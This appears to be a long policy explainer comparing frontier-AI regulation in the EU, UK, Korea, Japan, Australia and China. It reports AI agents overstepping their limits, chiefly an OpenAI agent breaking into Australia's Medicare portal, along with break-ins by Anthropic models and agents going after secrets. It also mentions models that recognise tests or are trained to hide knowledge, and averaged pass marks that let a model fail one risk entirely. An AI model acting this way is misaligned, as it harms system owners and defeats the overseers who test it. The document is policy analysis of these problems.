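No harmonised standard covers the AI Act's duties for frontier models. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems, and Article 55 lets frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is available. A standard would give developers the presumption of conformity, which the Code does not, so they have a reason to want a standard and to help write it.

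ISO/IEC 42001 applies to how a frontier developer is managed, as it does to any other company. ETSI has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, and SC 42 has a project on *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. None of these specifies how capable a model may be before its developer has to stop.

If the Commission requested a harmonised standard for frontier models in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in June 2030. The Commission's reform aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, which is still very slow for frontier models.

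The science of evaluation also cannot yet support much of what such a standard would need to contain. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests, but the result of a dangerous-capability test depends on the testers' effort and the tools they give the model, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. Even a reproducible result may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. The checklist also calls for wording that leaves no arbitrary choices, which is hard to write because developers and regulators have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

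If a published standard contained the actual test questions, developers could train their models to answer them or to hide relevant knowledge. The standard could instead describe how to build and run a test, while a testing institute kept the questions secret. But the institute would then have to make choices that companies might call arbitrary.

Other parts of evaluation are ready for standards now. A standard could specify what testers must record, how they report uncertainty and how they isolate a model from the internet. Isolation is mostly ordinary computer security, and a tester can check it by trying to reach an outside server before the model starts. Such a check could have shown that the models had internet access in the tests that led to Anthropic's three break-ins.

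## The United Kingdom: government testing and the attempt to legislate

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, but no law makes developers cooperate with it. This suited the government, which wanted few new rules. In a written answer in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, for example when a bank or hospital adopts one. In September, AISI reportedly lost early access to several new American models. A month later, the government added a clause on AI agents to a bill already in Parliament.

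### How AISI influences developers

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Developers that have agreements with AISI give it *pre-release access*, permission to examine a model before launch. The testers look for dangerous abilities and try to get around the model's safeguards, then tell the developer what they found so that it can fix problems before launch. AISI also publishes some of its results and briefs ministers.

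*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

In 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Such testing may lead a developer to improve its safeguards, but AISI's influence is hard for outsiders to measure. If AISI finds a way around a model's filters and the developer fixes it before launch, customers see only the repaired version.

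Its influence on ministers is easier to see. In late November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, and read out parts of a letter from AISI. AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. It added that it was highly uncertain about this. At the same hearing Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. He had received the letter only that weekend, when he also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the letter was probably not the only reason for these announcements.

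### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. ITPro reported that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times, citing British officials, suggested that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

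On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. AISI had tested Astra before its release, so if the official was right, American testers must have finished early enough to leave AISI some time.

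AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In the passages ITPro quotes, de Zoete said that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic, and that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. A regulator might have threatened Anthropic with a fine, but AISI could only keep talking to the company and explain the situation to Parliament.

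On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He said ministers had worked on this with the developers and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. AISI was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported American request, however, concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan's statement does not mention Mythos 5.1.

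Bloomberg called the announcement a reversal of American policy and asked Narayan how long it would last. He was confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but NDTV Profit quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI can still test models released during the dispute, which lasted about six weeks, but its findings can no longer influence the decision to launch them.

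### Whether to make access compulsory

Some members of Parliament concluded from the dispute that voluntary testing is too fragile. An informal request from the White House in September was apparently enough to stop it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had already complained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to give AISI legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

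The opposing view is that Britain needs the models more than their developers need Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the UK has no developer of general-purpose models and relies on quick access to American and Chinese ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The British government also relies on frontier models for its own security, and in two pilot programmes used them to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments.

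The UK has no law on frontier models, so the 7% figure cannot be the result of one. But a law that made companies wait for a government test could increase the figure. Such a law might also make testing less useful, because developers could become as guarded with AISI as they are with the EU's AI Office.

A British law would also have had a limited effect on the September dispute. If the White House only asks a company to withhold a model, the company could reply that British law requires it to let AISI test the model before selling it in the UK, which might be enough to get AISI access. But the company would have to obey an American order like the one in June, and could then comply with British law only by keeping the model off the British market. Compulsory access would therefore protect AISI against reluctant companies and mild political pressure, but would not help much against a US government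 determined to keep a model in the US.

### How a bill becomes law

The government chose to address AI agents through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The bill started in the elected House of Commons and then went to the mostly appointed House of Lords.

| Stage | Dates for this bill | What happens |
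|---|---|---|
| First and second reading | 12 November 2025 and 6 January 2026 | The government presents the bill, and MPs debate its purpose |
| Committee | February 2026 | A small group of MPs examines each clause |
| Remaining Commons stages | 16 June 2026 | All MPs can debate amendments and vote |
| House of Lords | June to autumn 2026 | Peers go through similar stages |
| Return to the Commons | Late November 2026 | MPs consider the changes made by the Lords |
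| Royal Assent | After both Houses agree on the text | The bill becomes law |

A government with a majority in the Commons can defeat almost any amendment there. On 16 June, for example, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). No party has a majority in the Lords, and peers can debate every amendment a peer proposes. The Commons can later remove what the Lords add, but the government often offers a compromise to avoid a defeat.

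The proposal for an AI "kill switch" shows how an outside group can use this process. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The amendment would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Eleven MPs supported the idea, but the government did not endorse it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

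By early September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Because this followed the summer's break-ins, the campaign may have had little to do with it. In any case, an off switch in a British data centre would not stop a model running in Texas.

### The clause on AI agents

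The government proposed its own amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After a consultation with industry, ministers will make *secondary legislation*, detailed rules issued under a power in an Act of Parliament.

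Commentators describe the clause very differently. Smith writes that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. If an energy company used a foreign model, the law could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power for the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

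The two accounts may emphasise different parts of the same text, but they suggest different effects. A power to gather information after an incident helps investigators learn from it, while a power to require tests could prevent the incident but would also give developers more reason to delay a British launch.

The trigger also leaves gaps. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard works on AI security, says the company's defences stopped one of its own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Because there was no incident, any report under the bill would be voluntary. He also points out that if a firm lets an agent run for weeks without monitoring it, its lawyers could argue that the firm lost no oversight because it never had any. Miller may benefit commercially if the law requires more monitoring, but the wording seems open to this argument.

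The bill's scope leaves another gap. Lord Birt complained that it covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and leaves out much of the economy. The clause might not apply if an escaped model broke into a British software company outside those sectors, even if it could attack a power station next.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, had criticised the plans on 12 October for placing no obligation on AI developers. She worried that only the victims of an incident, such as an energy company, might have to report it, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. An energy company can describe what an agent did to its network, but only the developer may know how the agent got out and whether it had behaved this way before. The amendment partly addresses her criticism by giving the government new powers. What developers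 must do depends on the secondary legislation.

Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny. She expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity for either House to examine it, but MPs debated it again in late November, after the Lords had added AI agents to the bill. According to Miller, when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. This suggests that ministers had not settled how they would use the power, which supports Smith's complaint. If so, outsiders still have a chance to influence how it works.

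### Ten gaps and a new regulator

A *select committee* is a group of MPs from several parties that examines the work of a government department. It can question witnesses and recommend changes. The government does not have to accept the recommendations, but by convention it replies within two months.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI safety on 13 October, the day after Narayan's statement. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned AISI and senior officials last. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November, five weeks after the first hearing.

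The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The EU has at least a partial answer to most of them.

| Gap in the UK | Closest EU measure |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | The Code of Practice lets each company propose its own risk tiers |
| Legal power to access models | The Commission can demand access |
| Independent checks of safety claims | The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
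| Controls on training, testing and internal use | The Commission says its rules apply, but lawyers disagree |
| Safety evidence before release | The Code's signatories normally report by the time of release |
| Compulsory incident reports | Providers must report serious incidents |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A recall cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model |
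| Liability and redress | Product liability law covers software sold from December 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The AI Office has a reporting channel |

On the first gap, the committee wants to go further than the EU. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits.

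According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the proposed regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The committee wants a bill to create the regulator in the next parliamentary session. It also wants the rules to apply during development, which would avoid the EU's argument about models that escape during testing.

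Separating the regulator from AISI is meant to let developers talk openly to AISI's scientists while another body decides on penalties. But if the regulator can ban a model because of AISI's findings, developers may become as cautious with AISI as with the regulator. One way to preserve some trust would be to let developers fix faults AISI finds in voluntary testing before the regulator can use them as evidence. The regulator will also need people who understand frontier models, and AISI already has to compete for them.

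The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction. The regulator could therefore stop a company from selling a model in Britain more easily than it could pause a training run in California. Its power over training would depend on how much the developer valued British customers, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU.

The government's response is due around 18 January 2027. Burnham's announcements in late November dealt with some of the same concerns, but setting up a Cabinet committee does not give anyone the power to stop a model. A response that promises a bill by a set date and names the department responsible would be a good sign. If the government only "accepts in principle" that developers should face more scrutiny, it will have committed to very little.

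### Where an outsider can enter

The easiest way to take part is to send written evidence to a select committee or to the MPs examining a bill. It is free, and committees publish most of the evidence they accept. In a submission on the cyber bill, published by UK Parliament, a group concerned about severe risks from future AI explains that autonomous systems fail in unintuitive ways that are easy to miss. MPs without a technical background can use such an explanation to question a minister. The business committee has opened a call for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

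While a bill is in the Lords, an outsider can ask a peer to propose an amendment, which can be very short. Baroness Kidron proposed adding the words "an AI product or service" to a definition in the cyber bill. She wanted to find out whether the definition covered generative AI models, according to the explanatory note published by UK Parliament. Such a *probing amendment* can succeed without a vote, because the minister has to explain what the law means, and courts can sometimes use that explanation later. A peer is more likely to help someone who supplies the exact wording and a paragraph explaining what the current text would miss.

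By December, it was too late to propose new topics for the cyber bill. When a bill returns from the Lords, MPs deal with the changes the two Houses still disagree on. Someone who wants to widen the clause on AI agents should therefore prepare for the consultation on secondary legislation. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is likely to run it because it is responsible for the bill.

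The consultation could settle much of what critics found unclear. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident. He also wants companies to monitor agents while they run, because several break-ins came to light only months later. A useful reply to the consultation could describe an agent that reaches a live system but does no damage, and propose wording that would require its developer to report such a case. Parliament can normally only approve or reject secondary legislation as a whole, so the wording is much harder to change after the consultation.

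## National laws in Korea, Japan, Australia and other mid-sized countries

Most governments have no leading AI developer of their own and no well-staffed testing institute like the one Britain could offer developers in return for access to their models. These governments have made quite different choices. South Korea has a binding law with small fines, Japan has a law without penalties, and Singapore mostly builds testing tools. Australia dropped its plans for an AI law in 2025 and returned to them in 2026.

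| Country | Instrument | Whom it covers | Who is in charge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies whose AI affects Korean users, with extra duties for the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | Developers and users of AI, who should cooperate with the government | Headquarters led by the prime minister | None |
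| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools, since 2019 | Companies that choose to use them | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Companies that choose to follow them | IT ministry and existing regulators | None in the guidelines |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in June 2022 | Would have covered high-impact systems | Would have been a commissioner under the industry minister | Lapsed in January 2025 |
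| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Would cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Would be led by the data protection authority | Up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per breach |
| Australia | AI standards, with a bill due in 2027 | Would cover frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Would be a new regulator | "Significant", with no amount set |

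### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, even if the company has no office in Korea. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. For *high-impact* AI, such as software that helps decide on loans, jobs or medical treatment, their further duties include risk management and human oversight.

Article 32 sets out the duties for large models. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which is ten times the EU's figure and the same as California's and New York's. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. No Korean developer is known to have trained a model above the threshold, so for now the duties would apply to foreign companies.

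A developer above the threshold has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle. It also has to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the ministry. The Act doesn't specify which tests are enough or how much risk is too much, and Korea has no equivalent of the EU's Code of Practice to settle either question.

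A foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any one of several tests. The main ones are worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, and an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's safety results and deals with the ministry. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. Officials can therefore reach someone without asking a foreign court for help, although the representative may know very little about how the model was trained.

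The maximum fine is 30 million won, for companies that don't tell users about AI, don't appoint a representative, or ignore an order to correct or stop a violation. A developer that neglects its Article 32 duties therefore risks a fine only if it ignores a ministry order to comply. In the EU, a provider with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine tens of thousands of times larger. A large developer will probably comply with the Korean law, but more to maintain good relations with the government and its customers than to avoid the fine.

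The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The government finished the decree only shortly before the law took effect, so small companies had a reasonable case for more time. But the grace period, which will last until at least 22 January 2027, leaves outsiders with little evidence of whether the law works. A ministry request for a foreign developer's Article 32 results is the first thing to look for once it ends.

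### Japan's reliance on guidance

Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly promotes research and adoption. Under the act, the government must adopt a national AI plan, and companies should cooperate with government policy. When AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate, give the company guidance and inform the public. Japanese officials have said that informing the public could include naming companies that behave badly.

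Guidance is much quicker to change than a statute, and existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply to AI. Publicly naming a company works best when it has a reputation to protect in Japan. A foreign developer with few Japanese customers can ignore both the guidance and the publicity.

An early case in Japan shows how hard it is to measure the effect of one government's actions. In January 2026 the Japanese government asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but authorities in several other countries, some with the power to impose fines, were pressing the company at the same time.

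### Singapore, India, Canada and Brazil

Singapore tries to make testing easier for companies. It released a toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 and later added one for testing language models. In 2025 a pilot programme paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Anyone can adopt the tools, which gives Singapore some influence over how other countries test AI. The government also brings researchers together for the Singapore Consensus. However, testing is voluntary, so a company can still sell a product that fails.

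India's November 2025 AI guidelines recommend relying on existing laws for now and adding new ones only where a gap appears. But since February 2026, the government has required online platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. Platforms that don't comply risk losing their protection from liability for what users post.

Canada proposed its AI law in June 2022, before ChatGPT, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The minister proposed amendments on general-purpose systems in late 2023. Combining AI with other contested subjects had slowed the bill, and it was still in committee when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. The Canadian AI Safety Institute survived because the government had created it in November 2024 without a statute. The institute has 50 million Canadian dollars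 over five years and can study models, but it cannot compel companies to act.

Brazil's bill would go further than any of these. It sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and would also make developers pay for copyrighted material used in training. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also pass it and can still change the text, so someone who wants a different definition of a general-purpose model would do better to contact a deputy than a senator.

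### The Medicare incident in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament in November. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

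A fault in the portal let the agent run its own instructions on the server without a password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency didn't see the email until the next day, and confirmed the fault on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, 92 days after the breach.

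OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. The other nine show that the Australian government also had no procedure for this kind of report. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister described the breach as "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications, but less than eight weeks later the government used the breach to justify a new regulator.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and called it unacceptable. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

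OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for itself and that a law could provide one. Reporting would also cost these companies less than other Australian demands, such as paying for the creative works they use in training.

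Before any new law was passed, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring models in real time during tests and had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Bad publicity would explain this change in practice at least as well as the prospect of legislation.

### From incident to proposal

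The breach did not cause Australia's return to legislation. A Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) had recommended a dedicated AI law in November 2024, with general-purpose models on its list of high-risk uses. The government instead published a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 that dropped the idea of mandatory "guardrails", according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the plan created the AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers. The government did not formally respond to the Senate committee until April 2026, 17 months after its report (Australian Government, 2026).

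On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced that he would legislate national AI standards after all. His speech dealt mostly with data centres, energy and copyright, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. The agent had already broken into the portal by then, but nobody in the Australian government knew. The breach gave the government a reason to add strict safety duties to a bill it was already planning, which is much faster than starting a new one.

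The next steps came quickly. A joint committee of both houses was already holding an inquiry into AI, with hearings until 9 October. On 12 October it sent the prime minister a letter of early advice, and on 10 November the government announced its plan. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier AI companies:

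- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and use
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt when standards and rules change.

Each of the six matches a recommendation in the committee's letter. A witness who wanted to influence that letter had less than three weeks after the breach became public, too little time to design a reporting system from scratch.

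On 30 April, seven weeks before the breach, the charity Good Ancestors called for published safety frameworks and a system to collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, modelled on the mandatory reporting of aviation accidents. The system could begin with voluntary reports to an existing agency and become mandatory later, according to the charity's submission to a consultation on critical infrastructure, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026). EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that the charity had also surveyed 64 experts in 2025 and concluded that no Australian regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI.

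There is no public evidence that the government drew on the submission. The EU and California already required incident reports, so officials could have found the idea elsewhere. The Senate committee's 2024 text was also ready, but it was designed for high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine, and would have applied poorly to an agent that escaped during a test. Prepared text seems to help most when it addresses the failure that has just happened, and nobody can be sure in advance what that will be. Good Ancestors partly avoided this problem by asking for reports of incidents in general.

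### What the bill still has to settle

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and here nobody told the agent to break in. The Australian Federal Police said it had not opened an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime.

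The announcement does not define a frontier company or give the size of the penalties or the deadline for reports. The Medicare case is a useful test for any draft. A rule that covered only leaks of personal data would have missed it. A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have forced OpenAI to report by about 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor models while they run.

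The joint committee's final report, published around the end of November, makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes two that matter most for foreign developers. Under the first, evaluators inside each company would have "employee-like access" to its systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on foreign institutes to do the evaluations and share the results, and the British access dispute in September showed how easily another government can interrupt that.

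The second would stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it discloses in a compulsory incident report, though they could still investigate independently. Without such protection, a company has a reason not to look too closely at its own logs. But if the company holds nearly all the evidence, as OpenAI did, an independent investigation may find little, and the protection could amount to immunity. A compromise would be to protect only reports that are complete and on time.

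The government expected to publish more details of its standards by the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027, so people with views on these questions can still influence the draft.

### Whether small markets can only follow

Mid-sized countries have a reason to follow the rules of larger markets, because a company may leave a country if complying costs more than its profit there. Suppose a country provides 1% of the revenue of the invented company from the earlier example, which earned $40 billion a year at a margin of 50%. The company makes $200 million a year in profit there, so it would leave rather than obey a national rule that cost $250 million a year. If the rule only required a risk assessment that the company already writes for the EU, the extra cost would be close to zero and the company would stay. This favours thresholds and duties that match those of larger markets, as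 Korea's computing threshold does.

Small countries also depend on models that another government can withdraw, as the United States did with Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* warns that Australia would have little recourse if it lost access. The US government has already objected to Australia's online safety plans and its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

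One reply is that small countries can be a model for others. Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the UN, told TimesLIVE that Australia's record of regulating technology despite American resistance put it in a position to lead other countries on AI. Small countries can also act together. On 21 September, Australia, Singapore and more than 20 other countries backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The call is not binding, but in bodies where each country has one vote, such as ISO, twenty governments with the same position can decide the outcome.

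A small country can also be the first to try a rule. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Albanese called Australia a "first mover". That description would be more accurate for evaluators with employee-like access or a "failure to prevent" offence, if parliament adopts them, than for incident reports and safety frameworks, which the EU and California already require. Larger countries could then see what the new rules cost and whether companies leave. They would learn much less if Australia lacked the people to enforce the rules, and the head of the Australian Computer Society has already asked where those people are in the government's plan.

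Australia also has leverage beyond its market share, because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large Australian data centres that still need official approval. The government could make access for its AI Safety Institute a condition of that approval. But it also wants the investment, and developers can build in other countries with cheap land and energy, so it can ask for access more easily than for a veto over a launch.

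## How China makes AI rules

Unlike Australia or Korea, China has frontier developers of its own, so its government can regulate them directly. Its rules have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their models in mainland China. The rules matter abroad mainly because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish open-weight models that people worldwide download.

### From idea to binding rule

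*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. The priorities of President Xi Jinping and the Communist Party shape how officials understand it. Academics, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over solutions, and ministries turn some of them into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi managed the AI rules in detail, and he could often trace provisions to scholars or think tanks.

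The rules on deepfakes show how this works. Face-swap videos alarmed the public, and between 2017 and 2020 regulators asked policy analysts and technical institutes for options, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Meanwhile, the technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a more harmless-sounding name for deepfakes, and regulators used it in their 2022 rules. Journalists and academics, who lack Tencent's resources, have also had some influence. After they documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food couriers, regulators added protections for workers to their 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

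The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted these rules. It borrows experts from institutes under other ministries and publishes a draft for comment. It then asks other ministries to co-sign the final text, which gives them a reason to help enforce it. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, later specifies the tests. Ministries can issue such rules without a legislative vote, so the process can be much faster than in the EU.

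Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC could keep its lead once the rules went beyond online content. Other ministries did become more active in 2026. The commerce ministry proposed export licences for AI models in October. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260, while a planned China-led world AI body would represent the country abroad.

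China has not enacted the comprehensive AI law that Sheehan expected. The government announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, but in August 2026 a foreign ministry official still spoke of speeding up research into legislation.

### Filing a chatbot with the regulator

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Companies and scholars objected, and the final version was significantly less restrictive, as Sheehan's paper notes in an update. It asks companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Seven government bodies issued it in July as the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and it took effect on 15 August.

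The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. It submits the filing to the provincial branch of the CAC, which passes it on to the national office. The filing includes a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

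A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), describes the tests. It has applied since November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

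| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of such content |
| Answers, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
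| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

Because the pass marks are averages, a model can pass while failing completely on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions must include only 50 on terrorism, or 2.5%. If the sample has the same proportions, about 25 of its 1,000 questions concern terrorism, and a model that gives a harmful answer to all 25 can still score 97.5%. The refusal test has a similar weakness. It requires 20 questions on each risk in a bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and a model that fails all 12 can still refuse 96%. Such failures may be tolerable for offensive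 jokes, but a single correct answer about making a pathogen more contagious could do great harm.

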